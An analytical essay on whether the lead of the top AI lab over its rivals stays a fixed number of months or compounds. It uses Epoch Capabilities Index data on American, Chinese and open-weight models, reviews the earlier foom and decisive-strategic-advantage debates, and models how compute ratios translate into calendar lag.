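# The gap between frontier AI labs: fixed lag or compounding lead

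## The two models and the quantities they use

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest capability available. At any given time one lab has the strongest model, and forecasters disagree about how its lead will change. Some expect it to stay at a roughly constant number of months, with rivals matching the leader's models after half a year or so. Others expect the lead to compound, because the lab with the best AI can use it to build the next AI sooner.

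Whether the gap is a fixed lag or a compounding lead determines, among other things, whether a leader can slow down without losing first place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on international agreements to pause AI development, starts from the common objection that a government that holds back its own labs may lose the technological lead to a foreign program. A company that wants to spend extra months on safety testing has the same worry about its competitors. It can stay first while it waits only for as long as its lead lasts.

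The gap between labs also affects how concentrated power could become. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes what might follow once AI systems do the work of AI researchers. If the resulting burst of progress is large enough for the frontrunner to pull very far ahead, power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. A lead that never exceeds a few months may not prevent this.

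### Lag, gap and catch-up time

"How far ahead?" can mean several things, and Gan keeps three of them apart.

The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If a lab finishes a model in June that matches the leader's model from the previous December, its calendar lag is six months.

The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on some capability scale at one date. One widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model.

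*Catch-up time* is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today.

The lag has an advantage over the gap because it does not depend on the choice of scale. Stretching the upper half of an index widens every gap there but leaves every lag unchanged. A claim that labs are "drifting apart" in capability therefore means little unless the scale is specified.

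Under the *fixed-lag model*, the calendar lag stays about constant. Under the *compounding model*, being ahead makes a lab progress faster, so the calendar lag grows. The fixed-lag model does not limit the capability gap, and this causes a good deal of confusion.

### The same six months, three times the gap

If two labs follow the same path up an index at 15 points a year and the follower is six months behind, the gap between them is 7.5 points.

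Now suppose the path gets steeper past a certain level, P, so that any lab beyond it progresses at 45 points a year. The leader reaches P first and for the next six months moves three times as fast as the follower. The gap in scores grows from 7.5 points to 15 after three months and 22.5 after six, so the leader appears to be pulling away. Then the follower reaches P and speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. The calendar lag stays at six months throughout.

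How the acceleration affects the lag depends on its cause. In the case above, each lab speeds up when it reaches a certain *level* of capability. Suppose instead that both speed up on the same *date*, for example because better chips reach every lab in the same month. Both labs then start gaining 45 points a year at the same time. The gap stays at 7.5 points, but the trailing lab can now cover that distance in two months, so the lag shrinks from six months to two.

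The lag grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader did at the same stage. If the follower speeds up to only 30 points a year when it reaches P, perhaps because it has fewer chips than the leader had then, it will be at P + 30 one year later. The leader will be at P + 67.5, having passed P + 30 ten months earlier.

| Case | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs at 15 points a year | 7.5 points | 6 months |
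| Each lab speeds up to 45 when it reaches level P | 22.5 points | 6 months |
| Both labs speed up to 45 on the same date | 7.5 points | 2 months |
| Leader at 45 past P, follower at only 30, one year after the follower reaches P | 37.5 points | 10 months |

There is a general rule behind the table. Write v_L(c) for the speed at which the leader passed capability level c, and v_F(c) for the speed at which the follower passes the same level later. As the follower climbs, its lag changes, per point of capability, by

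1/v_F(c) − 1/v_L(c).

In the last row, the lag grows by 1/30 − 1/45 = 1/90 of a year per point. Over 30 points that adds four months, which takes the lag from six months to ten. The lag grows over any stretch of the scale that takes the follower longer than it took the leader, and shrinks over any stretch the follower covers faster. Comparing the two labs' current speeds doesn't show whether the lag is growing, because the labs are at different levels today.

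Two people can therefore look at the same scores and both be right when one sees a widening gap and calls it a runaway lead, while the other sees a steady lag and says the race is as close as ever. They disagree only if one of them expects the follower to climb the steep part more slowly than the leader did. A chart of this year's gap cannot show whether that will happen, because the follower has not reached the steep part yet.

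### Why a six-month lag is not six months of slack

If the leader stops and the follower repeats the leader's path at the leader's old pace, the follower catches up after a time equal to the calendar lag. But a follower usually learns from the leader's results, and it has less left to learn from them as it gets closer.

Gan models this with two terms. The follower's speed is its *own research speed*, a (the progress it would make without learning anything from the leader), plus a share δ of the current gap G, which it closes each month by learning from the leader. That share is the *copying rate*. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a + δG per month. With constant a it reaches zero after

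T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u compares copying with own research at the moment of the halt.

The first row of the table illustrates the effect. The follower keeps pace at 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Suppose 0.25 points of this, a fifth, come from its own research, and the remaining point a month comes from copying across a gap of 7.5 points. Then δ is about 0.13, u is 4, and the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the calendar lag. By the time the gap has halved, the follower has slowed to 0.75 points a month, and closing the last point takes more than three months.

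Those proportions are close to Gan's own. He takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from copying. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. None of these quantities has been measured; the lag and the catch-up time are the scenario's judgments, and the copying share is derived from them. The rule that copying slows in proportion as the gap narrows is also an assumption, though a reasonable one. A follower that could keep absorbing the leader's old results at full speed until it caught up would need only six months.

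The result still matters for a pause. If a leader's rivals mostly copy, they take longer to catch up than the calendar lag between them, and they take less time if they do strong research of their own. In Gan's example, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

One of the three quantities can rise while another falls and the third stays the same. In Gan's scenario, two countries agree to pause and keep to the agreement, but both continue installing chips. After a year the capability gap is unchanged, so a treaty inspector who measured only the gap would conclude that nothing had changed. The calendar lag, taken literally, has grown from six months to 18 because a year has passed. The catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 8.6 because a follower that secretly restarted would now have more computing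 power. After two years it is down to 5.7 months.

### Where the question comes from

The argument predates the labs it is now about. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could outrun everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is their word for a very fast rise in capability).

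Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the improvements to itself, planning to emerge suddenly at the end and dominate most industries. He asked readers what would persuade them that this plan had even a slight chance of success. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built hypertext and the computer mouse in the 1960s to get better at building such things. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

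Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Cumulative advantage, where earlier wins help a firm win again, widens it. Information leaks narrow it because rivals copy the best, and shared standards narrow it further by making leaked information easier to use. He thought leaks had grown over history, so the winners in farming and industry were much less dominant than those among the earliest life on Earth. Unless new barriers to sharing information appeared, he expected the next great jump in growth to be worldwide rather than confined to one project.

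Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He compared the process to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to how far somebody has already pushed it, so that its position grows exponentially.

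The wheelbarrow picture suits a single project racing ahead of a world that has no wheelbarrow, but it is less useful for a race between labs. If two such wheelbarrows start six months apart, the front one is always faster and the distance between them grows every day. They still remain six months apart, because the second has the same speed at each point of the road as the first had there. Hanson, summing up Yudkowsky's case, wrote that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins. That is true, but self-improvement open to both labs does not establish that one of them has a faster growth *rate*.

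In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses how a project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom argues that a faster takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) widens the gap, and that a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader completes its takeoff.

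This is the second row of the table. Bostrom's argument holds even if the lag never grows, as long as the path gets steep enough. Gan's scenario gives an idea of how steep. In it, the leader takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and covers the second half of that distance in about the last three months. A rival on the same path, six months behind throughout, would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

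Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with an advantage will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the advantage is large enough to make up for the group's size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability, especially one that surprised the world, could lead to a decisive advantage.

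Christiano's threshold is so high because he compares one team with the entire world economy, which is the right comparison for world domination. The threshold for a lead over other labs is far lower, because the leader only has to progress faster than a handful of similar companies, including whatever progress they make from leaks.

This literature also sometimes treats a lag in time as if it were a gap in capability. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a view its author had often heard, that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, so there will always be rivals "only slightly less powerful" than the frontrunner. Those rivals may be only slightly later, but how much less powerful that makes them depends on how fast capability is growing. The follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, describes a soft takeoff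 as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, a six-month lag equals five to fifty years of industrial progress, and an army fifty years out of date would be much weaker than a current one. The follow-up also concedes that one of the original essay's key arguments had an important flaw, so the essay is better evidence of how people framed the question than of the answer.

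Countries are a rough test of the compounding idea. The country with the most knowledge has mostly not moved further and further ahead of the next, even though knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. An obvious reason is that ideas spread across borders. How far the comparison applies to companies depends on how well, and for how long, a company can keep a secret.

### What decides a follower's speed

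Five factors affect whether a follower covers a given range of capability faster or slower than the leader did, and most of them can either speed the follower up or slow it down.

Compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, is the main input to training. A leader with a better product may earn more and buy more compute, which would leave followers short of it at every level they reach. But a lab that reaches a level later may get better chips for the same money.

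The length of the research cycle also matters. This is the time from an idea, through experiments and training, to a model that the lab can use for its next round of work. Forethought estimates that training a new top model takes about three months. At that rate, a lab six months behind is about two training runs behind, and a lab can't benefit from an advantage until the training run is over.

AI systems that do AI research create a research feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The leading lab has the better AI research assistant first, but the lag grows only if followers do not get an equally good assistant when they reach the same level, or if they cannot rent the leader's in the meantime.

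Copying tends to narrow the gap. Labs that are behind learn from published papers and from staff who change employers. They can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The last force is the effort each lab chooses to make. A leader with a comfortable margin may use some of it for safety work or customers, or it may try to extend its lead while it can. A lab that is behind may greatly increase its spending, or stop competing at the frontier and sell something cheaper. These choices depend in part on what each lab believes about the other four forces, so a leader that expects a fixed lag may act differently from one that expects its lead to compound, even if both are six months ahead.

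## Measured gaps between labs since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the fullest record of how leads have changed, with scores for models from every major lab since early 2023.

The method behind it comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent, and at either end it can't separate a good model from a better one. The index gets round this by fitting many benchmarks at once. In the description that Epoch AI gives, each benchmark has its own difficulty D and slope k. On a logistic curve of this kind, a model of capability C should score about

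1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D))).

Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the old benchmarks to the new ones, so the fit can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they have no test in common. The fit doesn't use dates, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. A point has no meaning by itself, but when the index began, five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

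### Reading a lag off the index

Researchers can find a calendar lag by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's best score. Measuring the lag is difficult because labs improve continuously but publish results only at intervals.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scored 136.6, and o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7. OpenAI must have passed 139.7 between those two releases, so R1 was between about one month (counting from o1) and four months (counting from o1-mini) behind. If OpenAI improved at an even pace between the releases, the lag was 2.7 months.

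The choice of starting point can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI's comparisons of Chinese and American models fit counting from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one has matched, which gives R1 a lag of four months. Counting from the release of the first American model that was better than R1 gives one month.

A lab's lag also grows by one month for every month it goes without a release, then shrinks or disappears on the day it releases a model, so a chart of the lag has a sawtooth shape. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than lags averaged over the year.

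### The leading American labs

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of the index for about a year. The second-longest stay, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

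Seven weeks suggests a frantic race between companies. But the count is of models, and a lab that overtakes its own model hasn't lost anything. In the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI, 17 models took first place between Claude 3 Opus and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, both included. Eight of them were OpenAI models that displaced another OpenAI model. First place passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 80 percent of the days in between. The first four times OpenAI lost the lead, it had it back within 12 weeks, and twice within four. (Labs also release at staggered times, which shortens stays at the top even between equals.)

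Rivals took only small leads. Claude Fable 5 stands 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 90 percent interval around each score is about six points wide. When Fable 5 first appeared on the index, ProPakistani reported the scores as 161 and 160 and noted that Anthropic had last led two years earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The odds that Anthropic was ahead in June 2026 are close to even, but the evidence that it had caught up is much stronger.

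The gaps have been larger below first place, and labs have both gained and lost a lot of ground. The lags in this table come from the same scores. The lower number is the time since the first frontier model that was better than the lab's, and the higher number is the time since the last frontier model the lab had matched.

| Lab | Model | Release | ECI | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
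| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | 1–2 months |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | in the lead |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 5–6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | in the lead |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 5–6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 2–3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | in the lead |
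| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 4–7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6–8 months |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1–2 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 7–10 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 5–6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6–8 months |

Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, scored more than 11 points below GPT-4. Google did not pass GPT-4 on this index until Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. It then led twice in 2025, for 16 days in spring and 23 days in late autumn. By August 2026, the best Google model with a score was one of its smaller Flash models, five to six months behind the frontier.

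Anthropic led in mid-2024, then trailed for nearly two years, at one point by about six months. It closed that gap in under nine months. xAI came within about three months of the frontier with Grok 4 and again with Grok 4.20 in February 2026, then fell about six months behind.

Meta is the most extreme case. In July 2024 it was a month or two behind the frontier. Llama 4 disappointed, and no Meta model on the index improved on it for a year. Just before Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, its best score was one that OpenAI had passed 19 months earlier. Muse Spark cut the gap to about five months. At the level of individual labs, a fixed-lag model doesn't fit these results well, and neither does the idea that a lab that falls behind stays behind.

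A gap measured on a single date can mislead. On November 17, 2025, no other company had matched the score that OpenAI's o3 had reached seven months earlier, although Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within 0.2 points of it. The next day, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took the lead.

For the months after August 2026 the best guide is another composite score, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 for first place at 53 points, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced, six points above its predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led later in the autumn, until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. (The firm had changed the index meanwhile, so the 53 and the 65 are not on the same scale.)

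Fable 5.2's lead depends on how long the model may think. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, in late November 2026, that the lead holds only at the maximum setting and that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. By the end of November, three companies had been first within about three months, and two of them could each cite a test they led.

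### Open-weight models: four months or six?

Comparisons between single labs are noisy because each lab releases only a few models a year. Groups of labs give smoother series.

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open model was four months and 8 capability points behind. The 90 percent interval for the capability gap was 7 to 11 points, and the 8-point average is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If five points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a leader 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

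The 8-point gap and the four-month lag seem inconsistent. The frontier has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year. At that pace, 8 points take 6.4 to 6.9 months, so a four-month lag looks too short by more than a third.

This follows from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. Because every score has some error, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results, refits the whole index on each resample, and compares the open model with each earlier closed leader. The open model counts as level with a closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. It can therefore count as matching a closed model that is probably, but not clearly, better. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rises from four months to six.

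This allowance is roughly 2.3 points, or two months of progress at 14 points a year. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model comes out ahead 5 percent of the time when its central score is 1.645 standard errors lower than another's. A 2.3-point gap therefore implies a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between two models. The published intervals for the open model Kimi K2.6 and the closed Gemini 3 Pro imply a similar standard error, 1.5 points, if their errors are independent.

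The 8-point gap is the average distance between the two best scores, so it includes no such allowance. The six-month and 8-point figures are roughly consistent. At 14 points a year, it takes exactly six months to gain 7 points, which is the low end of the interval.

The four-month figure measures only how long ago the closed leader was last too close to the open model for the data to clearly separate the two. The noisier the index, the shorter this lag, even if the models are the same. Six months is the better estimate of how long an open model takes to reach a closed one's level.

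For the period from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag of open models at three months. The increase to four months in the newer average is small compared with the two months that the choice of rule adds or removes. The newer average also covers only five months, during which the best open model changed a few times.

### Chinese and American models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over the three years to December 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led its index in that period came from the United States. The longest lag was at the start of the record and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Google also matched GPT-4 that month.

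Nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their lag should be about the same as that of open models in general. Most of the difference between the seven-month Chinese lag and the four-month open lag comes from the rules for matching models. For the Chinese comparison, Epoch AI uses central scores and treats two models as equal if they are within one point, which is much less generous than the 5 percent rule. On central scores, open models lag by six months, and the two series nearly coincide. Before 2025, the open lag was also shorter because some of the best open models were American, especially Meta's.

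The comparison ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which put it four to five months behind the frontier and above any Google, xAI or Meta model on the index at the time. Under the one-point rule, Epoch AI's September scores give an average Chinese lag of 7.3 months for January to August 2026, almost the same as for the previous three years.

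That steady average conceals large swings. The next table compares the best Chinese with the best American model at half-year intervals.

| Date | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 9.2 points | more than 9 months |
| 1 July 2024 | 4.7 points | more than 15 months |
| 1 January 2025 | 9.6 points | 4–6 months |
| 1 July 2025 | 5.5 points | 6–10 months |
| 1 January 2026 | 8.6 points | 9 months |
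| 1 July 2026 | 8.9 points | 7 months |

In July 2024 the capability gap between Chinese labs and the frontier was at its smallest, while the time lag was at its longest. Six months later the gap had doubled to its largest, and the lag was at its shortest. The speed of the frontier explains both. The best score hardly moved for a year after GPT-4, so a model just short of GPT-4 was only a few points behind, but its lag was measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Then the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, raised the best score by more than 12 points in six months. This left Chinese labs far below the best model in score but not far behind it in time.

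The July 2024 lag is also the least reliable entry. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, the best Chinese model at the time, scored 0.9 points below GPT-4 and 1.2 below Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year after GPT-4. If Qwen2-72B had scored 1.2 points higher, its lag would have been three to four months instead of more than 15. When the frontier is flat, an error of one point changes the measured lag by many months. The same error matters less when the frontier is rising quickly. A two-point error changes the lag by four months if the frontier rises six points a year, and by less than two months if it rises 14 points a year.

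Other measures give a different impression of how close Chinese labs are. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on the site fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, and many readers took this to mean that the gap had nearly closed.

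This is partly because February 2025 was just after R1, when the ECI gap was also unusually small, at about 3 points. The ECI gap widened again over the year. Arena ratings also have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them has no fixed meaning and doesn't convert into months. And voters choose the answers they like, which is a weaker test of ability on hard problems, where most voters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

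Government testers have found larger gaps. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek's V3.1 on public benchmarks and private ones it had helped build. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the problems on software engineering and cyber tasks. The test covered one company, and a stronger Chinese model was available at the time. The result is roughly what one would expect from V3.1's ECI score, which was at least eight months behind. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged by roughly four to eight months, a range that includes both of Epoch AI's figures for 2026.

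### What can go wrong with the measurements

All of these lags use release dates, but the thing of interest is when a lab had a capability. If the leader holds a finished model back for h_L months before release and the follower holds its own back for h_F, then

true lag = measured lag + h_L − h_F.

Delays before release don't affect the measured gap if they are the same length at both labs. But if the leader tests a model for four months before releasing it and the follower releases after one month, the leader is three months further ahead than the index shows.

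The choice of date can change the measured gap by months, as OpenAI's o3 shows. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented the model and its results, and a release date of 16 April 2025 for the version that Epoch tested. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score 13 months after the first date and nine months after the second. The 13-month figure is right only if the December model was already as good as the April one, which outsiders could not check.

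Some models are never released, so outsiders can compare labs only by their public models. In November 2026, Globaia reported on METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's figure for progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. If unreleased models were counted, the gap between the leading lab and its followers could be larger or smaller than the public gap, but no public series measures it.

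Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively, and their models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. This makes the lag of open models look shorter than it is. At the present pace, each point by which the index overstates open models' capabilities shortens their measured lag by about 0.9 months. An overstatement of three points would be enough to turn a true lag of eight and a half months into the six that Epoch AI measures, but nobody has established the actual amount.

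Saturated tests have a similar effect. Once several models get nearly everything right, a benchmark shows them as equal even if one is much better on harder problems. The makers of an index have to keep replacing its parts, and each replacement can change the ranking. The Turkish broadcaster's report TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* ("The leadership race in AI") describes what happened when Artificial Analysis updated its index three times in quick succession around GPT-6 Astra's launch:

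| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2, four days later | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

The firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy, and added tests of command-line work and workflow automation. It also raised the share of private tests from 20 to 45 percent. A five-point lead disappeared within a week, although neither model had changed. Fable 5.1 was still better at knowledge-heavy work and scientific computing, and Astra was still better at command-line software work and automation, so the overall leader depended on how much weight the index gave each kind of work.

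The ECI has more inputs and changes less, but its scores still shift because every new result changes the joint fit. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in May 2026 to 161.7 in September, a gain equal to two months of frontier progress, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by two points. Google held first place for two weeks in February and March 2026 according to the May scores, but never according to the September scores. A count of lead changes such as The Decoder's can therefore change when scores are revised, and a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that a lab is ahead.

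Safety measures now distort some scores as well. Claude Fable 5 declines certain requests, and an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer in its place. This happened on roughly 8 percent of tasks in the Artificial Analysis tests, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Some testers score the model as customers get it, while others try to measure what it can do. The same problem affects OpenAI's comparison with Fable 5.2. Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard left out nine that a fallback model had answered, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

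Finally, a single score per model hides differences between fields. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 155 overall but does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. At the present pace, five points amount to more than four months of progress, so a lab can match the leader in one field while being months behind overall.

### Is there a trend in months?

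Under the compounding model, followers should take longer than the leader to cover the same range of scores. The Chinese data span enough time to test this. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored 133.1, and Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored 157.3, so Chinese labs took 18.6 months to gain 24 points. The American frontier covered the same range in 18.7 months, assuming it advanced evenly between releases. The lag was 4.9 months at both ends of the range.

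This result fits the fixed-lag model very closely, but that is partly luck. If the comparison starts with R1, which came out less than four weeks after V3, the lag grows from 2.7 months to 4.9, because Chinese labs took 17.8 months to get from R1's level to Kimi K3's and the American frontier took 15.6. Both calculations use the same data and method, so the trend is unreliable because it depends on which of the two DeepSeek models the comparison starts from.

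The averages support the same conclusion as the first calculation. Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average, both up to the end of 2025 and in 2026. The open-weight average rose by one month, which is less than the difference made by the choice of rule. Among the American labs, the best follower was within four months of the leader on each 1 January and 1 July from mid-2024 to mid-2026, and less than a month behind on three of those five dates. GPT-4's year as sole leader is the only clear exception in the record.

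Even if the lag in months stays fixed, the capability gap widens when progress speeds up. The frontier rose by about six points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year after September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change to April 2024 and puts the acceleration at 90 percent. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and 8.2 at the faster one, so under a fixed lag the gap should have more than doubled. The half-yearly gaps since 2025 average 8.2 points, which is consistent with a fixed lag, but there is no clean baseline from before the acceleration, because GPT-4's early jump had already put nine points between the American and Chinese labs in 2023.

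Since the start of 2025, the half-yearly estimates of the Chinese lag have varied by about two months either side of seven, and an error of two points in a score adds nearly two months of uncertainty. A lead that grew by one month a year would be undetectable in these data, but one that doubled every year would be visible. Starting from five months in January 2025, it would have reached 14 months by July 2026, when the lag was seven.

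## Compute and the revenue that buys it

Chinese labs have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier with only a fraction of the leading American labs' computing power. A simple model of research suggests that the lag should be two or three times as long.

### What research compute buys

A frontier lab uses its chips to test ideas in experiments, train new models, run copies of its own models as programmers and research assistants, and serve customers. The first three uses improve the next model, and the fourth brings in money.

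Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two much smaller Chinese developers, spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers.

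With more compute, a lab can test more ideas at once and find out sooner whether an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one. Suppose a rival always has half as much compute. Compute grows every year at both labs, so the rival has today what the larger lab had one doubling ago. If the same compute produces the same progress, the rival's lag stays fixed at the time compute takes to double.

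### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader always has R times the follower's research compute, and both labs' compute grows at a continuous rate g per year. Research has diminishing returns, partly because parallel teams duplicate some of each other's work, so compute C yields C^λ of research effort a year, with λ between 0 and 1. A lab's capability depends on its total accumulated effort, and each step up may take far more effort than the last.

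After several years of steady growth, nearly all of that effort is recent, and the total is close to C^λ/(λg). If C_L is the leader's compute today, the follower matches the leader of τ years ago when

(C_L / R)^λ = (C_L · e^(−gτ))^λ,

which gives

τ = ln R / g.

The strength of the diminishing returns, λ, cancels out because it slows both labs equally. If compute grows fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or 1.61. The calendar lag then settles at 17 months for a tenfold ratio and about five months for a twofold one.

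The growth rate is uncertain. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from spring 2026, says that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which is close to fivefold a year, but also that it doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power.

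| Compute ratio | Lag if compute doubles every 7 months | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 17 months |
| 20 | 30 months | 22 months |

Slower growth makes the lag longer but doesn't necessarily widen the capability gap. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a lab's score, a lab with ten times its rival's compute leads by the same number of points in both columns.

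A new compute advantage also takes time to have its full effect. Assuming fivefold growth and λ equal to 1, if one of two equal labs suddenly got ten times the other's compute, it would lead by nine to ten months after one year and by 15 months after two. Chips that a leader installed this year may therefore have added little to its lead so far.

The lag keeps growing only if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's keeps growing. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's only fourfold, the lag increases by 1.7 months each year. A constant tenfold advantage produces a longer lag than a constant twofold one, but in both cases the lag eventually stops growing.

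### Why the observed lag is shorter

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. If the two Chinese companies spent similar amounts, each spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did, and the rule would put them at least 22 months behind. The actual lag is seven months, which the rule would predict for a ratio of only 2 to 2.6.

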